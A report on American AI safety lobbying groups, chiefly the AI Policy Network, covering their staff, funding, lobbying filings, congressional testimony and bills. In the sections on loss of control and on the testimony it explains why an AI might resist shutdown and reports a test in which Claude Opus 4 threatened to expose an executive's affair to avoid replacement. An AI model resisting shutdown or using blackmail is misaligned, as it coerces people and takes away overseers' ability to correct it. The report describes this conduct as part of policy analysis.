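# The AI Policy Network and other AI safety lobbying groups in Washington

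## What the AI Policy Network is and how it lobbies

The AI Policy Network (AIPN) is a small American nonprofit that lobbies the federal government, mostly Congress, to prepare for AI systems more capable than people. Daniel Colson founded and runs both AIPN and its sister charity, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which does polling, research and public education. AIPN is one of several Washington groups that came out of the AI safety movement, a loose community of researchers and donors who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

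Three terms are central to AIPN's work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. This could happen even if the AI is not malicious. A system that pursues a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and plans better than they do, has a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but AIPN considers it likely enough that the government should plan for it now.

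Many groups that lobby on AI focus on current harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and harm to children, but AIPN mostly does not. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 fundraising appeal, its chief operating officer, Jeff Starr, told donors that the group is different because it talks to policymakers directly about AGI and loss of control, and because it has unusual access to them.

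### Why one team runs two organisations

The split between AIPN and AIPI follows from US tax law. AIPI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts. It may educate without limit, but its lobbying is restricted. AIPN is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without a fixed limit but cannot offer donors a charitable deduction.

For tax purposes, a charity lobbies when it gives a legislator its view of specific legislation, or urges the public to do so. Telling a senator that superintelligence may be close is education, but asking the senator to co-sponsor a bill is lobbying. Both can happen at the same dinner, so a group that wants to do both needs somewhere to record the lobbying separately.

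A charity can choose a formula that limits its lobbying spending to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. For a charity with AIPI's 2026 budget of $3.87 million, the limit is roughly $340,000 a year. A team that wanted to lobby on a larger scale would need a 501(c)(4), but if it had only a 501(c)(4), it would lose the donors who want a deduction and the foundations that give only to charities.

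As a 501(c)(4), AIPN also does not have to name its donors publicly. Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political spending, complains that the same rule lets Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) on the industry's side of the debate, keep its donors private.

The AI Policy Institute's website describes it as an independent research organisation and says that Colson "separately" heads AIPN. The two are legally separate but close in practice. Starr told donors that AIPI supports AIPN's efforts, and some sentences in the two organisations' appeals are almost identical. Such pairs are common among American advocacy groups, and the arrangement is proper as long as charitable money doesn't pay for lobbying beyond the legal limit. But the people who commission AIPI's polls also lobby on the subject, which is useful to know when reading the results.

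### The people

Colson, the executive director of both bodies, previously co-founded Reserve, a financial technology company whose backers included Sam Altman and Peter Thiel. His particular contribution has been polling, which the team can show to politicians who are more interested in voters' views than in machine learning.

AIPN's national-security credentials come from Mark Beall. He was the first director of AI policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, then co-founded Gladstone AI, co-wrote a report on frontier AI risks for the State Department and ran a cloud programme for the defence industry at Amazon Web Services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* lists him as AIPN's President of Government Affairs, in charge of its dealings with Congress and the executive branch. He is also President of AIPI.

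Peter Wildeford is head of policy at both. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and has a strong record in forecasting tournaments. On his mentor page for MATS, a research training programme, he asks for help developing ideas for "future policy windows", when Congress suddenly wants a proposal and takes one that is already written. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder of the Center for AI Policy, guided AIPN's legislative strategy in 2025.

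Daniel Eth oversees the educational materials. He holds a doctorate in materials science, did AI governance research at Oxford and studies whether AI that automates AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid self-improvement. He was Director of Content at AIPN in 2025, and AIPI listed him as Director of Strategy in 2026. Starr, a former software entrepreneur, handles operations and fundraising for both organisations and signed AIPN's lobbying reports in April and July 2026. AIPI has also hired a communications director, Min Goodman-Cheng, who did the same job for the Senate banking committee under the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

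### Where the money comes from

In his 2025 appeal, Starr reported that AIPN had received $629,000 over the previous twelve months and held pledges of another $125,000, all from individual donors. It needed $1.17 million for the calendar year, which left a gap of about $412,000. Roughly 65% of the money would go to core staff, 20% to outside lobbying firms and 15% to overheads such as legal compliance, travel and offices. On a budget of $1.17 million, that is about $760,000 for staff and $230,000 for the firms. Starr asked for $100,000 in the appeal, and one donor, Jesse Richardson, gave all of it.

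AIPI is the larger of the two. In its 2026 appeal on Manifund, the crowdfunding site that also hosted AIPN's appeal, it reported about $2.3 million in income over twelve months. Of that, $1.635 million came from two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the rest seems to have come from individuals. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and had about $1.8 million in hand when it made the appeal. Its base budget for 2026 depends on further fundraising, since it is more than three times the previous year's spending and about $2 million more than AIPI had in hand.

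### From dinner to bill

AIPN's characteristic lobbying method is the long private meeting. Starr counted more than two dozen in about a year with what he called key members of Congress, split about evenly between the parties. Most were dinners, and each lasted one to three hours. Ordinary meetings in congressional offices are often with an aide instead of the member and often last half an hour or less, which leaves little time to explain why an AI system might resist correction. Starr named none of the guests, so outsiders cannot check how senior they were.

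AIPN retained the Vogel Group, a bipartisan lobbying firm, to plan political strategy, introduce it to members of Congress and help manage its lobbying. Beall then leads the discussions with members, using Eth's briefing materials and AIPI's polls. He also briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu, the caucus's vice chair, reposted his message about it. If a member is interested, the discussion can move from education about the general risk to lobbying for particular measures, such as security rules for data centres or transparency requirements for AI developers.

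A second firm, Skyline Capitol, registered to lobby for AIPN effective 15 April 2025, the same day AIPN's own registration took effect. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists three lobbyists: Chris Stewart, a Republican who represented Utah in the House until 2023, his former chief of staff Clay White and his former communications director Liam Anderson. The firm gave its issue area as intelligence, a field Stewart knew from serving on the House Intelligence Committee. It described the subject as awareness of transformative AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

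By mid-2026 the team had grown. In Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, AIPN named seven lobbyists:

| Lobbyist | Former posts (selection) | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Stewart | Member of the House, 2013–2023 | Republican |
| Anderson Ferguson | Member of the House, 2017–2025 | Republican |
| Clay White | Chief of staff to Stewart; legislative director to Rep. Jason Chaffetz | Republican |
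| Liam Anderson | Communications director to Stewart and to Rep. Mike Garcia; aide to Health Secretary Alex Azar | Republican |
| Shaun Taylor | Deputy chief of staff to Rep. Pat Fallon | Republican |
| Ethan Saxon | Chief of staff to Rep. Mikie Sherrill; deputy chief of staff to Sen. Richard Blumenthal | Democratic |
| Carrie Adams | Communications director to Sen. John Fetterman; digital director to Speaker Nancy Pelosi | Democratic |

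Former members and aides know their old colleagues and how particular committees work. When the Vogel Group announced that it had hired Taylor, for example, it pointed to his work for Fallon on the House Armed Services Committee through four rounds of the annual defence bill, one of the measures AIPN lobbied on in the spring of 2026. Ferguson is the newest of the seven. He left the House in January 2025, and federal law bars former representatives from lobbying Congress for a year. His name first appears in the report after the first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026). Republicans outnumber Democrats on the list five to two, although Starr had described the dinners as evenly split.

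Demand for AI lobbyists is growing. Oprysko (2026) reported for Bloomberg Law that AI-related lobbying brought in more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, and that more than 100 clients hired lobbyists for the first time.

### How to read a lobbying report

Most publicly verifiable information about AIPN comes from its filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Organisations must file every quarter if they discuss specific laws and regulations with decision makers or their staffs, according to the newsletter article *AI Lobby Expands*. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client and lists its income from that client. An organisation that lobbies for itself, as AIPN does, lists its expenses. Such an organisation may use either the Act's definition of lobbying or one from the tax code, so two groups that do the same work can report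 different totals.

The rest of the form has one page for each issue area, marked with a three-letter code. AIPN used four codes in the second quarter of 2026: DEF for defence, TRD for trade, BUD for the budget and SCI for science. On each page the filer lists the specific issues and bills, the bodies it contacted and its lobbyists, with any senior government posts they held in the previous twenty years. AIPN listed the same seven lobbyists on all four pages. It named only the Senate and the House as bodies it contacted, so it did not declare any of Beall's dealings with the administration that spring as lobbying contacts.

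Filers do not have to state which members of Congress they met or when, how much they spent on any one bill, or whether they supported or opposed it.

The list of lobbyists does not include Beall, Colson, Wildeford, Eth or Starr. The Act treats someone as a lobbyist for a client only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their time for the client on lobbying over three months. Beall can therefore direct AIPN's relations with Congress without being listed, as long as he spends less than a fifth of his time for AIPN on lobbying. Dinners about AGI in general would not count as lobbying.

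According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, AIPN reported spending $124,000 on its own lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and $264,000 for the year through September. AIPN registered only in April, so the other $140,000 should be from the second quarter. Legis1 added $85,000 reported by Skyline Capitol, for a total of $349,000.

That sum very probably counts the same money twice. An organisation that files for itself is supposed to include what it pays outside firms in its own expenses, and AIPN's later reports fit this rule, since they list all three Skyline lobbyists and Taylor of the Vogel Group. The better figure for April to September 2025 is therefore $264,000, which includes Skyline's fees. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* puts Skyline's total at $130,000 by the end of 2025, which implies another $45,000 in the fourth quarter. Neither tally covers AIPN's own spending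 after September 2025, so both omit the cost of the larger 2026 team, including in the third quarter, for which reports were due on 20 October. A full count would also need to check filings for AI Policy Network Action, whose name and stated purpose suggest a sister body. Chartwell Strategy Group, another Washington firm, registered to lobby for it with effect from 1 August 2026.

If AIPN spent the $1.17 million it needed for 2025 evenly through the year, it spent $585,000 in those six months, and less than half of that, $264,000, counted as lobbying. The rest presumably went to education, fundraising and running the office.

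AIPN spends far less on lobbying than the AI industry does. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests. Anthropic alone spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). That is about fourteen times what AIPN reported for its first quarter as a registered lobbying organisation.

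## The national-security case for preparing for superintelligence

On 25 June 2025 Mark Beall presented AIPN's argument to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China. The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how AIPN speaks to legislators who worry mainly about China. Beall testified alongside Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

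### Two races, three headings

Beall told the committee that the United States is in two races. The first is against China for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, with AI as the newest tool. The second is the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". The danger is that a developer in some country builds superintelligence before anyone has learned how to control it, in which case even a country that had won the first race could lose everything.

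He sorted his recommendations under three headings: protect, promote and prepare.

"Protect" means keeping American AI technology away from China. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in 2024. The estimate came from the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Wildeford co-founded. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips through cloud services, and Beall asked Congress to close that gap. He also asked it to set a capability level above which developers may not publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on chips they already own, which weakens the chip controls.

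"Promote" means selling American AI to allies and getting it to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, through what he called "deregulation and acceleration".

Under "prepare", Beall urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test whether advanced systems could escape their operators' control or be turned into weapons. He argued that legislators need such data to make informed choices for the public. He did not say which agency should run the programme, whether companies would have to take part or what should happen if a system failed. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for a red line, Beall named automated research and development, the point at which an AI system can build its own successors.

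The same heading included a "narrow dialogue" with China. Under Beall's conditions, the two governments would talk if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and they would discuss only the risks of superintelligence. Any agreement would have to let each side verify the other's compliance. Economic and military competition would continue.

Members also asked Beall about subjects outside his three headings. Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and he said that ideally federal safety rules would come together with preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. He warned that light regulation of nuclear energy had led to an accident and then to overregulation, and that the same could happen with AI. On jobs, he feared that people could become "unemployable" as well as unemployed.

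Beall had been much blunter a few weeks earlier, before an audience of AI researchers and policy staff. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Beall (2025) said that the AGI race with China "cannot be won", only survived. He called for a "grand bargain" and an AGI treaty with Beijing, and thought that the United States had perhaps 1,000 days to act. He also wanted the government to draw up plans for nationalising AI development in case it threatened the constitutional order. He did not mention nationalisation to the committee, and he proposed only a narrow dialogue instead of a grand bargain. The two statements are compatible, but a legislator who heard only the second would underestimate how drastic a response Beall was prepared to support.

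### The report behind the testimony

Beall's proposed test programme covers the same two risks, weaponisation and loss of control, as the Gladstone AI report, which he wrote in 2024 with the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, the State Department's nonproliferation bureau invited bids for the study in October 2022, after Beall and Jeremie Harris had briefed it on the subject. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

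*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on thirteen months of consultations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI labs. It proposes tighter export controls, a federal agency to license advanced AI, criminal and civil liability for developers, and an international agency to monitor compliance. As TIME reported, it also calls for Congress to ban training models above a certain amount of computing power. Its first page states that the views are the authors' own and not the government's.

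The weakest part of the method was its estimate of the risk, which came from asking technical staff for the odds that AI would have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, reported that these figures came from only five to ten people, by Edouard Harris's own count. That is too few to show what AI researchers in general believed, and people who agree to discuss catastrophe may be more worried than their colleagues.

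Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares Gladstone's concern about extinction, reviewed the study in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He largely agreed with its picture of the labs but thought it would not persuade an informed sceptic. He also considered its limits on computing power far too strict. The highest tier, which Gladstone considered too risky to develop, began at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and by outside estimates GPT-4, already a year old, had used about twice that. Someone on the Gladstone side replied that the numbers were only examples.

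Others rejected the approach as a whole. In Nextgov/FCW's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024), the former official called the risk of extinction "quite alarmist" and opposed onerous restrictions on frontier AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* linked the proposals to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, and pointed to Edouard Harris's past collaboration with a research institute close to the movement. Mowshowitz wrote that the movement had not funded Gladstone and had no links with it. Even if there were a link, it would be little evidence of whether the proposals are sound.

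By June 2025 Beall had dropped the licensing agency, the training ban and the criminal penalties from his recommendations and added deregulation, though his account of the danger had hardly changed. The most likely explanation is political. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban, and a Republican Congress is much more likely to support tests and export controls.

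### The argument in four premises

Beall did not set out his case as a formal argument, but it depends on four premises:

1. Superintelligence may come soon, and people may lose control of it.
2. Loss of control would endanger the United States whoever built the system.
3. The United States can compete with China and guard against loss of control at the same time.
4. Security agencies, and the committees that oversee them, are suited to the task.

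### Premise 1: it may come soon and escape control

The strongest objection is the lack of direct evidence. Gladstone AI conceded, as Krietzberg noted, that it had no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and it relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, was harsher, saying, "There's no science in X risk", meaning existential risk. Beall's testimony did little to answer this objection. He cited the warnings of Nobel laureates and the bunkers that some AI developers are reportedly planning, which show that the developers are worried but not that they are right.

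Clark had better evidence, from a test in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly in such tests, but stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. The experiment shows that current systems sometimes resist replacement, as the theory predicts, but it can't show that a future system would succeed.

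The sceptics' position on timing has weakened. In March 2024 the data scientist David Bader told Krietzberg that AGI was "a long way off", partly because chatbots made so many errors. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that by April 2026 members of Congress were meeting to discuss AI, including Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said at the meeting that he did not think AI would kill us, but he still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

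Atkinson's position suggests the best reply to the first objection. A ban on training is hard to justify unless the danger is fairly likely, but a test programme is much easier to justify because its purpose is to find out how likely the danger is.

### Premise 2: it endangers the US whoever builds it

Several people at the hearing thought it matters a great deal which country builds superintelligence. Representative Ritchie Torres expected that the first country to reach it would become the superpower of the century. Discussing the blackmail experiment, Clark said "we can manage this at home", but not in China, because American labs look for such behaviour and publish what they find. If he is right, an American superintelligence would be safer than a Chinese one, which makes the second race more like the first.

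Beall replies that nobody, American or Chinese, yet knows how to steer such a system, and that American control of the data centre does not help if the steering methods don't work. His own wording to the committee was less firm, since he said the danger would be greatest with "a hostile nation like the PRC".

A weaker form of the premise still holds. American caution may lower the risk from American systems, but it does not reduce the risk of an accident in China. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, with consequences for everyone, but she ran out of time before the witnesses could answer. The possibility she raised is the best argument for talking to Beijing, even if Clark is right about American labs.

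### Premise 3: the two races are compatible

Mahnken was the main critic of this premise at the hearing. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) warned that the United States could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtakes it. When Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, Mahnken answered, "Absolutely." But he did not want an unregulated market, and he supported export controls.

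Clark replied that safety helps sell products, as seat belts and airbags made people more willing to buy cars, and that he saw no trade-off so far between safe AI and competitive AI. Beall answered that only relative speed matters. If the United States slows China down with export controls, he argued, it can spend some time on safety and still keep its lead.

Mowshowitz criticized Mahnken's reasoning in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025). Mahnken had called China a "fast follower", a country that copies and improves on others' inventions. Mowshowitz argued that if that is true, speeding up gives China more to copy, and the United States can't respond by speeding up again every time China catches up.

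Mowshowitz liked Beall's picture of two races and thought the second was the one that mattered. But he was uneasy that Beall had adopted the phrase "American AI stack", Washington's term for American chips, models and software sold as a package. The phrase encourages politicians to focus on market share in chip sales, but he thought the important questions were who owns the chips and how the owners use them. He also disliked the constant talk of beating China, because speakers rarely explained what winning would mean.

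A further objection, which is this report's own analysis and not a published criticism, is that Beall's point about relative speed applies only to the first race. The second is against time, so absolute speed matters, and a lead over China helps only if American developers use it for safety work. Nothing under "promote" would make them do so, and more sales could finance larger and riskier models. The best reply is that much of what Beall wants to promote is the use of existing systems by soldiers and allies, which is different from building more powerful ones. That is true, but the companies that sell the existing systems also build the more powerful ones.

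### Premise 4: security agencies are suited to the task

Security agencies have staff with clearances, expertise in weapons and long practice in planning for unlikely disasters. An AI company's staff may not know how nuclear weapons work, so the company can't easily test whether its model helps to design one.

One objection is that these agencies already struggle with AI. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that dysfunctional procurement and a shortage of classified computing have delayed or ended AI projects. A classified test programme would need that computing. The agencies also have not always wanted the job. TIME reported that officials in the Harris brothers' early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said they were another department's responsibility.

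One reply is to fix the agencies, as the institute recommends. Another is to share the work. Clark wanted testing done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department that already works with intelligence and defence staff. AIPN seems to accept this, since it has lobbied to fund CAISI and give it a permanent basis in law.

Secrecy raises another problem, which is also original analysis. Beall wants the tests to inform decisions on behalf of the public, but neither the public nor most scientists could check classified results. Secrecy makes sense for findings on weaponisation, where the details could serve as instructions. The case for it is weaker for findings on loss of control, and companies such as Anthropic already publish similar results. A programme could classify the weaponisation findings and release most of those on loss of control.

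### Looking for common ground in China

Mahnken had told the committee he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about AI's risks. In April 2026 Beall went to find out, spending six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They travelled as private citizens about two weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company staff.

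Their subject was loss of control. Beall drew on Western and Confucian sources to make a philosophical case for restraint, and Elmgren explained technical methods of oversight, including using AI to monitor other AI. Kelly presented a system of "indications and warnings", an intelligence method in which analysts decide in advance which signs would point to a coming crisis and then watch for them. Gladstone AI had recommended a similar system for AI in 2024.

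In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) reported that they had found a basis for structured dialogue, and argued that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". This is weak evidence against Mahnken's suspicion, because the three went to China hoping for dialogue, named no Chinese participants and reported no commitments. The article also did not mention verification, on which Beall's proposal to Congress depended.

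Beall told Congress that the two governments should consider talks once uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Ten months later he was preparing for such talks without waiting for that point. This makes sense because two rivals can't work out how to inspect each other's data centres during an emergency.

### The bills AIPN lobbied on

AIPN's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 shows which parts of this programme the group lobbied Congress on. It lists 24 bills, if the House and Senate versions of a bill count as one and the two annual defence bills count separately.

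| Heading | Bills | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 4 | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act; AI Guardrails Act of 2026 (S. 4113); the House and Senate defence authorisation bills |
| Trade | 9 | Chip Security Act; Remote Access Security Act; Stop Stealing our Chips Act; Export Controls Enforcement Act; BIS IT Modernization Act; BIS STRENGTH Act; Overwatch; MATCH Act; AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
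| Budget | 4 | H.R. 8845, H.R. 1922, H.R. 8595 and H.R. 9495, given by number only |
| Science | 7 | AI Risk Evaluation Act; AI Whistleblower Protection Act; TEST AI Act; VET AI Act; AI Incident Reporting Act; CREATE AI Act; GUARDRAILS Act (S. 4216) |

Eight of the nine trade bills concern export controls, which makes these the largest group. The ninth is about AI's effect on jobs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. The AI Guardrails Act and the GUARDRAILS Act are separate bills.

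The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* calls this guide an "AI security playbook".

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to be able to verify their location, and companies would have to tell the government when they found that chips had been diverted. A chip could, for example, exchange signals with a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance.

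The AI Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the test programme that Beall requested. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it three months after his testimony. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems, partly in classified settings, for dangers including loss of control. The bill goes further than Beall's testimony by requiring developers to take part and barring them from releasing a system until they comply.

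Most of the list falls under two of Beall's headings. The export-control bills and the security playbook belong under "protect", and the bills on testing, incident reporting and whistleblowers belong under "prepare". Only the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing power and data, clearly belongs under "promote", although the two defence bills may contain measures of that kind. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that AIPN spends little of its time in Congress on the acceleration Beall praised at the hearing.

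## How three other groups differ from AIPN and where they cooperate

Starr told donors that AIPN stands out for its frankness about AGI and its access, and especially for combining the two. He called it "one of the only groups" that talks directly about AGI and still gets a warm reception from senior policymakers in both parties.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress on catastrophic risk from 2023 until it ran out of money in mid-2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spends more than AIPN and covers a much wider range of issues. The Alliance for Secure AI mostly runs public campaigns.

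### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none with political experience. Thomas Larsen was its first chief executive. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, joined as legislative director and later took over. Much of what outsiders know about CAIP's work comes from a fundraising appeal that Green-Lowe published in May 2025, when the group had about a month's cash left.

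CAIP was at least as frank as AIPN about the danger, telling policymakers that AI could cause human extinction. Green-Lowe said CAIP worried most about bioweapons, an intelligence explosion and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control as AI takes over their work. According to Legis1, nearly all its lobbying reports listed their purpose as mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose AI.

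CAIP was blunter than AIPN about the remedy. In April 2024 it published a complete model law, the Responsible AI Act, and a year later it issued a version with less bureaucracy to suit Republicans. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to undergo private audits. A small new federal office would check whether each audit was accurate and complete, and could block the system's release if it was not. Some developers already pay outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe pointed out that those evaluators have little bargaining power because no law requires an audit. A company can show them only a preview version or rush their work.

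The model law would also have let groups of people sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, and a developer could not avoid liability by shifting the blame to a business partner with no money. Wholesalers would have had to report when they sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government could have acted at once against a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Beall asked Congress for tests that would inform legislators, whereas CAIP wanted audits that could stop a product.

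CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that the subject tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". But he wanted the government to be able to impose a pause later, which it could not do without knowing who owned the chips.

His answer to the objection about China started from the same point as Beall's, that an uncontrolled superintelligence is a danger whoever builds it, but he added a rough comparison of odds. He argued that caution would seriously hurt the United States only if reckless development happened to produce an AI with its makers' values and China was so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it overtake. He thought this combination much less likely than China behaving responsibly. The comparison depends heavily on the delay being short, because if audits took a year, China could overtake from much further behind.

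### What CAIP achieved and why it closed

CAIP mostly lobbied congressional staff. Its lobbyists tried to hold a half-hour meeting about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers, and by May 2025 they had held 406 meetings. To reach staffers who were not interested in catastrophic risks, CAIP held panels on subjects such as AI and music and raised the larger risks there. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI dangers, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

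Green-Lowe's best evidence of success is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The edits included stronger powers for a safety office and protections for its officials' financial independence, but none of the bills passed. He also reported that legislative directors and committee lawyers regularly asked CAIP for advice. This matters more than the number of meetings because, as he conceded, junior staff will meet with almost any group once or twice. He did not name the three offices, and he was asking for money at the time. But his account includes the failures and is more specific than anything AIPN has published about its dinners.

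He learned that staffers kept asking what other groups thought of a proposal and whom CAIP represented, so CAIP recruited student groups at 25 colleges and kept in touch with industry and the arts. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP work* records that in November 2024 CAIP publicised a call by twelve organisations for Congress to pass bipartisan AI bills before the end of the year.

Legis1 counted $483,720 in lobbying by CAIP from December 2023 to March 2025 and attributed all of it to CAIP's own staff. That seems to be wrong, because ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists several outside lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to two House Republicans.

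CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year for a team of ten. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. By Green-Lowe's account, none of them offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. Green-Lowe thought they were mistaken. A former employee later gave more weight to CAIP's own errors, especially hiring too fast and putting people in jobs that didn't suit them. Both accounts may be right. The funders could settle the question, but most have not commented.

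Part of the explanation is legal. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) with no affiliated charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4)s, and another donor's pledge depended on a charity that the IRS had not yet approved. AIPN already had a charity, AIPI, to receive grants, including those from the same fund.

CAIP announced its closure in June 2025. In the group's last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. Four were on AIPN's list a year later: the Chip Security Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the VET AI Act and the CREATE AI Act.

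### How well AIPN's claim holds up

AIPN and CAIP are both frank, but AIPN may have better access, because a long dinner with a member of Congress is harder to get than half an hour with an aide. Nobody has shown that the dinners changed more bills than the meetings with aides did.

AIPN is also less frank in some settings than in others. At the lawmakers' meeting in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". In the account republished by the Office of Rep. Min, Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national-security concerns. His warning is a single sentence in a news story, and he may well have said more, but CAIP's lobbyists would probably have chosen a different emphasis.

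With CAIP gone, AIPN had less competition for a while, but that has changed. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. CAIP had thought that bringing up such a ban would end a meeting. The figures show that AIPN is no longer rare in raising superintelligence on Capitol Hill, though they don't show how ControlAI's briefings went. Starr's more modest claim, that AIPN raises the subject more than "most" lobbying groups, is still defensible.

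### Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI is also a 501(c)(4). Its president, Brad Carson, represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat and later served as under secretary of the Army. Its agenda looks quite different, covering AI's effects on children, workers and communities as well as larger dangers. ARI has lobbied on government spending for AI and on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Green-Lowe thought ARI was better placed than CAIP to win moderate measures, such as money for the federal standards agency, and was content to leave those measures to ARI.

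ARI also works on national security. It studies how AI could help people make biological weapons and has argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Because a former Pentagon official runs it, ARI can speak to defence-minded legislators much as Beall does. AIPN adds the claim that a superintelligence could escape its makers' control, and that this is itself a security threat.

ARI is also the biggest spender of the four. Legis1 put its lobbying spending at $2.81 million since April 2024 and listed $980,000 in fees to three outside firms. If Legis1 added those fees to a total that already included them, as it very probably did with AIPN, the true figure could be as low as $1.83 million. ARI therefore spent between $260,000 and $400,000 a quarter over the seven quarters to the end of 2025, two to three times AIPN's rate. ARI also has a political action committee, which is allowed to give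 money to candidates. The committee filed a report with the federal election regulator, the FEC (2026), before New York's June 2026 primary.

### The Alliance for Secure AI

The newsletter *Transformer* reported the Alliance's launch and CAIP's closure in the same week of June 2025, in *The moratorium fight continues*. The two groups do different jobs, so the Alliance is not CAIP's replacement. The Alliance is a 501(c)(3) charity that tries to reach voters and journalists as well as politicians.

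Brendan Steinhauser is the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI. The group's *Meet the Team* describes him as a strategist with more than two decades of experience who ran a communications firm with his wife and led campaigns on education and criminal justice. Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI* adds that he founded the group, ran campaigns for Republicans, including Senator John Cornyn, and organised for the early Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and federal power. Conservatives who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley may be more willing to listen to him than to an AI researcher.

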